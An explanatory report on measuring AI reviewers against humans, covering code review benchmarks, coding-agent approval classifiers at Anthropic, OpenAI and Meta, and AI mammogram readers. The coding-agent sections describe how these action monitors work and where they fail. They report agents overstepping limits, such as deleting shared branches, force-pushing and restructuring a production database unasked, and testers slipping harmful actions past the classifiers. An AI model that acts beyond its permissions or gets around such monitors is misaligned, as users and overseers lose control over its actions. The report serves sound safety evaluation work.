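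Some failures are harder to excuse. One file referred to a directory that didn't exist. The human reviewer pointed this out, but an AI reviewer praised the file for its correct folder structure.

Errors that got past the original reviewers and surfaced later make a useful second test, because a log of catches omits them. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced 174 known software defects back to the code changes that had introduced them. The best AI reviewers found about a third. An AI model had first removed the defects it classified as impossible to see from the code, so the share among all such defects is probably lower. But people had missed these defects, so a reviewer that finds a third of them adds something even if it misses many of the errors that people catch. The sample still leaves out defects that nobody has noticed yet.

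Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, replayed 90 code changes that AI agents had written for Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong. Three Claude models reviewed each change at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. Every combination of model and setting accepted at least 45% of the wrong changes. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of them at low effort and 45% at high effort, so one can learn little about a machine check from a test that doesn't use the settings the check will have in service.

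The answer key in a replay may also be wrong. When Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 of their labels, they revised 11. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the test that exposed the fault may have demanded more than the task required.

The machine may also have information that the original reviewer couldn't have had. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, a person had confirmed that Java 21 was the current long-term version of the programming language, and two AI reviewers rejected this in favor of Java 25. Yang and colleagues count this as a fabrication, but Java 25 did become the long-term version in September 2025, so the models' answer may have been correct for a later date. A model can also gain an unfair advantage if its training data described the error and its correction.

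### Planting errors

Seeded errors avoid the selection problem because the tester knows about every one, including those that everybody misses. Anthropic's dangerous commands and the wrong prescriptions in the Dutch pharmacy test were seeded errors, and researchers have also planted errors in radiotherapy plans. But a planted error may be easier to find than a real one.

Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, tested AI code reviewers on both planted and real bugs. They scored each model by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of errors found with the share of objections that are right. The best model scored 0.847 on 100 planted bugs and 0.066 on 50 real ones. Much of the gap comes from the size of the code changes, since the typical change with a planted bug had 5 lines and the typical one with a real bug had 117. The score on real bugs is probably too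 low, because a program built the answer key by marking the lines changed in the eventual fix as the bug's location, and such fixes often include unrelated tidying. Even so, results on planted errors should not be used to predict performance on real ones.

The result can also depend on how common the errors are, or how common the reviewer believes them to be. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, asked an AI model to review short financial briefs, each with nine figures about three companies. Some briefs contained one planted wrong figure. The model could look up the true figures one line at a time. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes of work and each error that reached the client as 10 hours.

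In one part of the experiment, 12 of 40 briefs (30%) contained an error. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it let no wrong figure through. When he told it that only 3% contained an error, it made no lookups in 29 of the 40 briefs and let a wrong figure through in 9 of the 12 that had one. The errors got through because the reviewer checked less. Whenever it did look up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. Adding an instruction to treat the stated 3% as unverified helped very little.

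The experiment tested one model, which was following a cost calculation in its instructions, but it shows how a seeded test could badly overstate a reviewer's performance in service. If the tester plants many errors and tells the reviewer to expect them, the reviewer will check everything and score very well. In service, with instructions that describe the work as reliable, the same reviewer may check almost nothing. Anthropic's design was better in this respect because it planted only one command in a session of otherwise ordinary requests.

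A tester could also raise or lower the catch rate by changing the mix of errors. Lijo's reviewer, when limited to between one and nine lookups, caught 89% of the figures that belonged to another company in the brief, but between 44% and 67% of other kinds of error, such as transposed digits.

### Running the machine in the shadow

In shadow running, the machine reviews live cases alongside the person, and the tester records its verdicts but does not act on them. The test includes real errors at their real frequency, and the tester can count the machine's false alarms without risk to patients or passengers. The two reviews stay separate only if the person does not see the machine's verdicts.

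Yang and colleagues report something close to this from ordinary use. A person and an AI reviewer had both examined 139 changes that included an instruction file written by AI. In 109 of these, the person raised at least one concern that the AI had missed. But the reviews weren't blind, and a person who has read the AI's comments has no reason to repeat them, which makes the two reviewers look more different than they are. The count also leaves out what the AI caught and the person missed.

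The greatest danger in shadow running is investigating only the cases in which the human and the machine disagree, which is tempting because they are few and interesting. Suppose Anthropic had done this without knowing which commands were dangerous. It would have confirmed the 806 disagreements as dangerous and accepted the 137 joint blocks, for a total of 943 dangerous commands. That total leaves out the 110 dangerous commands that both missed, so the classifier would have appeared to miss 6 of 943 (0.6%) when it actually missed 116 of 1,053 (11%). Shen and colleagues rechecked every label for a related reason. If a tester rechecks only the labels that the machine contradicts, any corrections can only raise the machine's score.

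To find errors that both reviewers missed, someone can take a random sample of the cases they both passed and examine it more carefully than either of them did. The sample has to be large if errors are rare, and the examiner will miss some errors too.

### Simulating what would have happened

A self-driving car with a safety driver poses the question the other way round. The machine acts, the person sometimes takes over, and afterwards nobody can observe what the machine would have done. Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Alphabet, published a method for working this out. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, applied it to 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all of it with a trained operator behind the wheel. The method has four steps:

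1. The simulator takes the car's position, speed and sensor recordings from the moment of the takeover, and runs the driving software forward for a few seconds.
2. It checks whether the simulated car would have overlapped with the recorded position of anyone else.
3. If so, it replaces the other road user's recorded movements with a model of how a person would have braked or swerved, since they would have been reacting to a different situation.
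4. If the two still touch, analysts estimate how serious the collision would have been.

In more than 99.9% of takeovers, the simulated car touched nothing. The team counted 29 simulated contacts and 18 real ones, and expected none of the 47 to cause severe injuries. Only a tiny fraction of takeovers had anything to do with safety, so the 99.9% doesn't mean that operators who took over in alarm were nearly always wrong.

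Waymo made the test much fairer by simulating each takeover with the software the car was running at the time. The newest version would probably have done better, partly because engineers had used these same takeovers to improve it.

The result of a simulation still depends on assumptions about how other people would react. In one case, a car approached the Waymo vehicle in the wrong lane. In the simulation, the Waymo vehicle stopped and the other car hit it at 29 mph, because the team assumed that the other driver was impaired and would not react. An alert driver might have avoided the collision. Waymo's models of human reactions are proprietary, and Schwall and colleagues call such simulations "informative, but not definitive".

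Simulation suits driving because the outcome is known within seconds and a collision is hard to overlook. It would be much harder to simulate what happens to a patient after a pharmacist fails to phone the doctor.

Quartz (2026) reports that over more than 220 million miles, Waymo's robotaxis had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers on the same routes. This direct evidence is a better measure of safety than the 2019 simulations, but it doesn't test whether the car would have made a human operator's catch, because it compares the car with an ordinary driver rather than with the same car plus an attentive operator.

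### How many errors a test needs

Suppose a machine check catches every error in a test. Its true miss rate may still be above zero, and the size of the test determines how far above. If the check misses a share p of errors, the chance that it catches n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that a perfect score leaves open at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

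A perfect score on 100 errors therefore allows a miss rate of up to about 3%, and a perfect score on 1,000 allows up to about 0.3%. The approximation is too pessimistic for very small tests, but the exact formula still allows a high miss rate. Checking NORAD's display against the raw sensor data would have worked in all four alarms, but even if they had been a random sample, that result would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 53%.

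Lijo used the same rule to decide whether the financial briefs needed a reviewer. The model that drafted them made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, so its error rate was probably below 2.1%. At the prices in the instructions, checking every line was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error, so the review could have been skipped. The 140 briefs came from only 20 sets of company filings, so the 2.1% figure is somewhat optimistic.

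When the rule is applied to a machine check, n is the number of errors in the test, not the number of cases. If one prescription in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, showing that a check misses fewer than one such error in 1,000 takes about 3,000 errors, and so about 3 million prescriptions. Someone would also have to find every error in those prescriptions by other means. Planting 3,000 errors is quicker, but the result then covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

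The sample is even smaller for a match rate, because only the cases the person caught count. Showing that a machine makes at least 99% of the person's catches requires it to match about 300 of them without a miss. Collecting that many would take about 2,200 testers if they blocked dangerous commands as often as Anthropic's testers did.

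## What happened when AI took over approving the actions of coding agents?

A coding agent can do almost anything its user can do on a computer, including deleting files, publishing code and changing a live database. Claude Code's original safeguard was to ask the user for approval first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that users approved 93% of these requests. By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

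Users' settings are better evidence that people had stopped reading approval requests than a high approval rate is, since most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. By June 2026, about half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Some rules allowed every command. Many more allowed any program in Python or a similar language, which gives the agent almost as much freedom. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval requests turned off. Without an automated check, then, many users' commands would have run with no check at all.

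### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, became the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. It sorts the agent's actions into three groups:

1. Fixed rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files. They also honour narrow permissions that the user has set, such as running a code formatter, but auto mode suspends the very broad ones.
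2. Edits to files inside the project folder go ahead too, because the user can review them later in the project's version history.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the March version) works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that outputs only yes or no and is instructed to block when uncertain. If it blocks an action, the model processes the same material again with step-by-step reasoning and can lift the block.

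More than 20 rules, written in ordinary language, describe what the classifier should block, such as irreversible deletions, sending internal data outside the company or switching off logging. The classifier has to judge what an action would do, so if the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier examines the script. It also has to treat anything the agent decided by itself as unauthorised. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of the code, and the agent began deleting branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block the deletions because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

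Anthropic lets the classifier read the user's messages and the agent's commands, but removes the agent's explanations and the output of earlier commands. If the agent wrongly concluded that a deletion was safe, its explanation might mislead the classifier too, and command output can contain text from people the user has no reason to trust. This is an unusual defence against common-cause failure because it withholds the data most likely to mislead both the agent and the check, rather than giving the check extra data. Anthropic also tried giving the classifier the full transcript, but it did worse on overreaching actions. With only the commands, the classifier missed the fewest overreaching actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

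If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell without the missing output whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. Anthropic has since restored a few facts. The classifier now receives the project's current state before a command that could discard unsaved work, and it checks whether the destination is public or private before an upload.

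A block doesn't normally interrupt the user. The agent is told the reason and instructed to look for a safer way, not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, control returns to the user, or the session ends if the agent is running unattended.

### What the classifier missed

Anthropic tested the March version on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
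|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| 52 real overreaching actions | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The slower judgement reduced false alarms from about 850 to 40, but it more than doubled the misses. It could not have reduced the misses, because it re-examines only actions the fast filter has blocked. Anthropic accepted more misses because a filter that stops one ordinary action in 12 would make the agent tiresome to use, and users switch off safeguards they find tiresome.

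The 52 overreaching actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set includes both actions that people caught and actions that they may have let through. Anthropic doesn't report the two separately, so the 17% can't be converted into a match rate. The figure is also imprecise, because about 9 misses in 52 are consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from 9% to 30%. Still, a real agent had attempted these actions in real work, which makes them a more realistic test than the blatantly dangerous commands that Anthropic later showed to paid testers.

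In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user might tell the agent to clean up a pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code, and the agent might try to do so with a force-push, a command that overwrites the shared history. The classifier would flag the force-push as dangerous but treat the cleanup request as permission for it, although the user never mentioned overwriting anything. It also sometimes treated the user's approval of one action as permission for a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

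A more capable model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but it still couldn't know what users meant as well as they do, because it would have only what they typed. When an action is clearly dangerous and it's unclear whether the user consented, the sensible thing is to ask them. The agent sometimes does this after the classifier blocks an action, but in these cases the classifier didn't block anything, so the agent went ahead without asking.

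Anthropic has since designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, whether or not the user has consented. A user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command personally. The classifier still has to recognise such an action, but it can no longer allow one by mistaking the user's words for consent.

### Harm in ordinary use

Anthropic also looked for harm in customers' sessions from May and June 2026, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. It started with sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity grade of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Harm graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of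 flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions.

This comparison points in the same direction as the experiment with paid testers, but it is much weaker evidence because users chose their own mode instead of being randomly assigned one. Those who chose auto mode may have been more experienced or given the agent different work.

The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't give the share of sessions flagged in each mode. If the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, then at Anthropic's rates about 6 of the flagged manual sessions and 7 of the flagged auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, and auto mode would be slightly worse.

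Under manual approval, a person may not have reviewed the harmful command, because many users had rules that let commands through. Auto mode suspends the broadest of those rules, and that alone could account for part of the gap. The grading also relied on a model to judge what the user had asked for, which is the judgement the classifier tends to get wrong. If both models misclassify the same vague request as consent, a harmful action that auto mode allowed would not be counted in auto mode's 2.4%.

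### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, where it can edit files in a chosen folder and run local commands but can't reach the network or the rest of the computer. It needs approval for anything beyond that. Since April 2026, users have been able to leave the approval to a second AI agent, Auto-review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Under manual approval, the user would have been asked about the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and asked the user about the remaining three.

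The sandbox handles most actions without any judgement about what the user meant, leaving only 7% for the reviewer.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer reads the agent's visible messages and command output as well as the user's messages. It can also look up missing facts before it decides, though it rarely does. OpenAI withholds only the agent's hidden reasoning. The two companies made opposite choices about command output, and their published tests can't show which is better because they used different actions.

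The reviewer can also refuse an action the user has approved. A user can approve one more attempt at a refused action, but Auto-review checks that attempt too, and under the policy the user's approval doesn't count for some kinds of action. Codex stops the agent after three refusals in a row, or 10 within the last 50 reviews.

In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues rightly present this as a measure of usability, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. To measure safety, they had to create synthetic cases, because OpenAI's own traffic contained too few dangerous actions. The reviewer refused 90.3% of the synthetic cases of overreach, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. Anthropic's classifier caught 83% of real overreaching actions but 94% of synthetic data transfers, so these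 results don't show that OpenAI's reviewer is better.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security. It examines an action only when the agent asks to leave the sandbox, so it doesn't check for damage done inside. They add that it isn't meant to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look harmless. Testers trying to deceive these classifiers have got harmful actions past both companies' systems. Anthropic reduced its miss rate on one set of such attacks from 12% to 7%, but neither company considers the problem solved.

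### The makers' advice on high-stakes systems

In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". It said that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. In August, Anthropic reported that auto mode had matched or beaten manual review on every measure, but in the same announcement it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

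The two statements are compatible because Anthropic compared auto mode with ordinary users and paid testers, not with an engineer who knows a production system and reads every command that could affect it. The cause of the classifier's misses is a good reason to keep that engineer, who knows which database is live and who else depends on it. Much of this never appears in the conversation with the agent.

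But the advice is hard to follow through vigilance alone, because an engineer who has to approve hundreds of routine commands may tire as the paid testers did. It works better as a fixed rule for a few commands. Organisations can add absolute prohibitions to auto mode, for example on any change to the production database, so that a person has to run those commands. However, someone has to list them in advance. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that tried to restructure a production database on its own initiative, and its user may not have thought of the session as high-stakes.

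### Approving code without a second programmer

After an agent writes code, a second programmer traditionally reviews it before it joins the shared version. Agents have made this step a bottleneck. At Meta, the number of changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, and the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. Approving a bad change is usually less dangerous than approving a bad command, because automated tests run first, companies can release the change gradually, and they can often reverse it.

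Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe a system called RADAR that approves some changes without a person. A change has to pass fixed rules and then a risk score, which a model calculates from past changes that caused failures in Meta's live services. Finally, a language model reads the code. It must place every part of the change in a safe category, such as removing unused code, and be at least 8 out of 10 confident. The requirements depend on where the change came from:

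| Source of the change | Main requirements for skipping human review |
|---|---|
| A program that makes one fixed kind of edit | Meta has approved the program; no AI review of each change |
| An AI agent following a standard set of instructions | No failures from those instructions in 60 days; risk score in the lowest 20%, or 50% for trusted instructions; AI review |
| A person | Eligible author; risk score in the lowest 5% by default; AI review; stricter final checks, without which a person reviews the change after release |

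People still review open-source code, code subject to financial-reporting law, and anything in which the language model finds a sign of risk. An agent's approved change also waits a set time before taking effect, during which a person can reject it.

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and released 331,720 of them. RADAR-reviewed changes were later reversed at a third of the rate for other changes, and caused failures in live services at one fiftieth of the rate. These figures show that the process can run at a very large scale without obvious disaster, but they don't show that AI review is safer than human review, because RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to fail. In the paper's example, a risk score puts 60% of the failure-causing changes in the riskiest 10%. The failure rate in the other 90% would then be (40 ÷ 90) ÷ (60 ÷ 10), or about 7%, of the rate in the riskiest group, whoever reviewed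 them. RADAR's reported rates also include about 200,000 changes that it reviewed but did not release.

A fairer test would look only at changes that used to go to people and no longer do. Meta could have run this test when it relaxed the main risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues report that safety did not get worse, but they give only overall rates, not rates for the newly eligible changes. A footnote gives more direct evidence of what a person would have caught. Experts examined the failures, and none "were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". This probably means that a human reviewer would not have prevented any of them, but the wording is ambiguous, and the experts were judging with hindsight.

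PyTorch, an open-source library for building AI models, has adopted a version of RADAR with tighter limits on who can use it. In its May plan, PyTorch (2026) restricted automatic approval to maintainers who could already approve changes to the files in question. The aim was to save time on easy-to-review changes without lowering the standard. At that point, the main project did not accept AI-written code that nobody had reviewed. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that the system was in use by November. Other projects can now do something similar on GitHub, the code-hosting site. Since September, its AI reviewer has been able to give approvals that count towards a project's requirements if an administrator turns this on, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026).

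Anthropic's position on approving its own code changed more abruptly. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, published when Anthropic released its AI review product, left approval to people. By October 2026, Claude was writing about 90% of Claude Code, and many changes no longer needed a second person. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes the process. Several AI agents look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on whether each finding is real. A separate review covers security, and an unresolved finding from either review blocks the change. A classifier then decides whether the change needs approval from nobody, one person or two. Some parts of the code always require a person. Anthropic's staff use new features before customers do, and the team can quickly switch off whatever breaks.

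Between June and September, the number of changes more than doubled and the share that the team had to reverse fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, but the team had no comparison group, and better models or smaller changes could have produced the same result. The total damage may not have fallen, because doubling the number of changes while cutting the share reversed by 40% would mean 20% more reversals. The reviewers may also share blind spots with the model that wrote the changes, since all of them are Claude. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026), an outside developer, reports logs in which a second model found a serious bug in 29 of 51 changes that Claude had passed.

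OpenAI has had an AI reviewer comment on all of its internal changes since at least December 2025. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they accepted missing some problems in order to reduce false alarms. In September 2026 the reviewer gained the power to block engineers' code, according to Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers’ code* (2026). The best evidence that such a reviewer catches problems that humans miss comes from the software company Datadog, which ran Codex on old changes that human reviewers had passed and that had contributed to failures. OpenAI reports that in about 22% of the incidents examined, the responsible engineers said Codex's comments would have made a difference. But the engineers already knew what had gone wrong, which makes a relevant comment easier to recognise,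 and the percentage doesn't show how many useless comments Codex also made.

False alarms matter more once a reviewer can block a change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one change at Anthropic went through more than 50 rounds of AI review overnight, and that a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. Edward Yang, who works on PyTorch, had a similar problem with Claude, so he wrote down when a reviewer should insist on a correction. His post on PyTorch's developer blog covers faults that were already in the code, may never occur in practice or would do little harm. He says the answer depends in each case, but as a first rule he suggests fixing older problems in a separate change.

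## What happened when AI took the place of a second mammogram reader?

Breast screening programmes can find out what a human reviewer would have caught, whereas software companies that let AI approve code rarely do. Two people have usually examined each mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast), their verdicts are on file, and later records show which women had cancer. Researchers can therefore run AI on old mammograms and compare its verdicts, woman by woman, with those of the reader it would replace.

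### How two readers share one decision

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years. Two readers, mostly radiologists and specialist radiographers, examine each mammogram, which is called double reading. Each reader decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, in which one or more experts review the images and make the final decision. Some centres also arbitrate cases that both readers want to recall.

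An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening round. Programmes use these cancers to judge how much they miss, but many do not result from a reader's mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) reviewed the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. For 82 of the women, radiologists could find nothing abnormal even in hindsight. In a similar review of 46 cases, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists judged that the original readers had plainly missed 8 cancers and that 19 had shown no sign.

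### The NHS study of 50,000 women

The UK has about 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, which makes the second reading an obvious place to save work. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested replacing the second reader with AI in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, using the records of 50,000 women from two London screening centres. Google made the AI and employs several of the researchers. The AI couldn't process 8.7% of the cases, such as those of women with breast implants, and the analysis covered 45,602 women.

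The researchers compared two ways of reading the same women's mammograms. One used the verdicts of the two original readers, and the other replaced the second reader's verdict with the AI's. The original arbitrators had never seen the AI's verdicts, so 22 NHS readers, working in pairs, arbitrated a total of 8,732 cases again across both arrangements. In cases involving the AI, they saw the boxes it had drawn around suspicious areas.

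| After arbitration | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of women with cancer recalled) | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer not recalled) | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| Human readings before arbitration | 91,204 | 45,602 |
| Arbitrations | 3,449 | 5,283 |

Sensitivity looks low because the study counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months of the mammogram, including those found between screenings and at the next round. The confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity runs from 0.7 points worse with AI to 3.2 points better. A 0.7-point loss is well below the 5-point loss the researchers had agreed in advance to tolerate, but the result doesn't show that AI improved detection.

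Human readings fell by half, or by 46% after allowing for the women whose images still needed two people. Arbitrations rose by 53%, and more than doubled at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements. Warren and colleagues estimated the overall saving in reading time at 40%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. Applying that assumption to the counts in the table gives about 34%, and a companion study of five screening services found 32%, so a saving of a third is the safer estimate.

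### The correct recalls that people overruled

Arbitration removed most of the AI's apparent advantage. The next table converts the study's percentages into numbers of women. It counts a cancer as flagged if either reader recommended a recall.

| When the cancer was found | Cancers | Two humans: flagged → recalled | Human and AI: flagged → recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| At that screening | 352 | 352 → 326 | 349 → 325 |
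| Between rounds (interval) | 136 | 21 → 8 | 44 → 12 |
| At the next round | 235 | 30 → 13 | 80 → 19 |
| Total | 723 | 403 → 347 | 473 → 356 |

A human reader paired with AI flagged 70 more cancers than two human readers did. After arbitration the difference was 9, small enough to be due to chance. Arbitrators decided against recalling 93 women with cancer whom the AI had flagged. Of these cancers, 13 had been found at the original screening, 28 were diagnosed between screenings (interval cancers) and 52 were found at the next round.

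Some of the refusals were reasonable. Warren and colleagues knew the location of the cancer in 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of those the AI marked the wrong place. Recalling those women would have been correct partly by luck, and the follow-up tests might have focused on healthy tissue. In another 20, the AI marked the cancer but also other spots, which may have made it look unreliable. The refusals are hardest to excuse for the 24 women in whom the AI marked only the cancer.

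Arbitrators also had earlier mammograms for three-quarters of the 93 women, which the AI doesn't use. A spot that hasn't changed in three years is usually harmless. Under Meehl's broken-leg argument, this sort of extra fact should justify overruling a formula, but here it may have misled arbitrators about some slow-growing cancers.

Still, acting on every AI recall would have meant further tests for 3,124 women who did not have cancer. The arbitrators correctly stopped 2,307 of those recalls, sparing about 25 healthy women further tests for each cancer they wrongly dismissed. They had trouble telling which women had cancer because the AI showed them boxes but no confidence level for them. Only one of the 22 arbitrators had used such a system before.

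People may also treat a machine's opinion differently from a colleague's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists in Strasbourg reviewed first readings made by either a person or an AI. The odds that they would correct a wrong first reading were about twice as high if it came from the AI. The extra corrections mostly removed false alarms, but the radiologists also dismissed 13 correct AI findings.

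The London results give a baseline for human disagreement. When both readers were human, the new arbitrators dismissed 26 of the 352 cancers found at the original screening, because different people were now deciding. When AI replaced the second reader, they dismissed 27. The arbitrators were working on old cases with no patient waiting, which may have affected their decisions.

### Did the AI catch what the second human caught?

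The companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), used the same AI on the mammograms of 115,973 women, 2,001 of whom had cancer. Before arbitration, two human readers found 40 cancers that a human reader and the AI missed, 35 of them high risk. The human reader and the AI found 231 cancers that the two human readers missed, 215 of them high risk.

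The first reader was the same person in both arrangements. So the 40 lost cancers must be ones that the first reader missed, the second reader flagged and the AI did not. To find out what share of the second reader's contribution this was, one also needs the number of cancers that only the second reader flagged. The first readers flagged 874 cancers, and the detection rates in the paper imply that the two readers together flagged about 995. The second reader therefore added about 120, which gives a two-by-two table like the one for Anthropic's dangerous commands:

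| Cancers the first reader missed | AI flagged | AI missed |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader flagged | about 80 | 40 |
| Second reader missed | 231 | about 775 |

**The AI caught roughly two-thirds of the cancers that only the second human reader had caught.** It missed the other third, but found a larger number of cancers that neither human had flagged. Including the first reader's catches would raise the match rate to about 96%, but that would overstate the AI's performance because the first reader, who isn't replaced, supplies most of the matches.

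The figure of 231 should be adjusted downward. Arbitrators in London rejected most of the AI's additional finds, and arbitrators elsewhere would probably do the same. The figure also includes cases where the AI flagged the right woman but marked the wrong spot. The AI marked the exact lesion in 58% of the interval cancers it flagged. The human readers can't be checked in the same way because they didn't mark locations digitally.

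The label "high risk" also tells us little about which cancers were lost. Kelly and colleagues apply it to every invasive cancer (one that has spread into surrounding tissue) and to the most abnormal of the non-invasive ones, so a slow-growing invasive tumour gets the same label as a very aggressive one. Nearly all the cancers in both groups qualify, and the difference between 88% of the 40 and 93% of the 231 could easily be due to chance.

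### The cancers each tends to miss

In a German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) added an AI product called Transpara to ordinary double reading for 15,356 women. Together, the two radiologists and the AI found 115 cancers. The radiologists found 105 of them and the AI found 102. Replacing one radiologist with the AI would have caught the 10 cancers that only the AI found but missed 4 or 5 others.

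Nine of the 10 AI-only cancers were invasive, and all nine were of a slow-growing, hormone-sensitive type. Four were lobular cancers, which can be hard to see because they often distort the surrounding tissue without forming a clear lump. The AI found 13 of the 14 purely lobular cancers in the study, and the average radiologist found 7.

Four of the 13 cancers that the AI missed were triple-negative, a type that tends to be aggressive and lacks the three receptors that many breast cancer drugs target. One of the four scored just below the AI's threshold, while the other three scored lower and appeared as plain dense patches. In total, the AI found 8 of the 12 triple-negative cancers, and the average radiologist found about 10. A difference of two cancers is too small to show that the AI is worse at finding this type, but it is the most worrying detail in the study.

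A cancer's size may also affect whether AI or a human reader misses it. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 cancers on which another AI product and human readers had disagreed. The cancers that the AI missed had a median width of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those that people missed. In Strasbourg, the eight cancers that the AI missed were also small, averaging 10 mm, and seven were masses. Of the 15 cancers that at least one human first reader missed, 6 were lobular, compared with 15 of all 95 cancers.

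The samples are tiny and each study used a different product, but together the studies suggest that AI is more likely to miss small, faint masses, while radiologists are more likely to miss lobular cancers and subtle distortions. If so, a radiologist and an AI complement each other better than two radiologists do, which fits the gains in the NHS data.

### What the Swedish trial tested

The best evidence on what happens to women afterwards comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report its final results for about 106,000 women. In the AI group, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 in the group with standard double reading. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.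 (The sensitivity figures are higher than the NHS ones mainly because the NHS studies also counted cancers found at the next round.)

MASAI used AI to triage mammograms and assist radiologists, not to replace a reader. The software scored each mammogram, sending those with low or intermediate scores to one radiologist and those with high scores to two. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Women with the most suspicious mammograms therefore had two human readers plus AI, which is more scrutiny than double reading provides. The trial supports using AI in this combined role, but it can't establish how well the AI would do as an independent second reader.

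The difference in interval cancers is also uncertain. The AI group's rate was 12% lower, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial's preset limit was 20% higher, so the result shows only that the AI arrangement was not much worse.

In MASAI, the AI group had 43 interval cancers (those found between screening rounds) outside the slow-growing type, compared with 59 in the other group. If AI were letting aggressive cancers through, the AI group should have had more. This bears on the German worry about aggressive tumours because, according to the manufacturer, both studies used the same algorithm. The result is reassuring for MASAI's arrangement, where every mammogram still had a radiologist who could see the AI's marks, but less so for simply replacing a reader with AI.

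### Judging the exchange

A programme can detect more cancers in total while missing some that it would have found before. MASAI could not identify those missed cancers because each woman was in only one group, so nobody knows what the other arrangement would have found in her. The NHS and German studies could, because AI and human readers examined the same mammograms. Evaluating the change therefore requires a paired study like these to identify the missed cancers, and a randomised trial to determine whether women end up better off.

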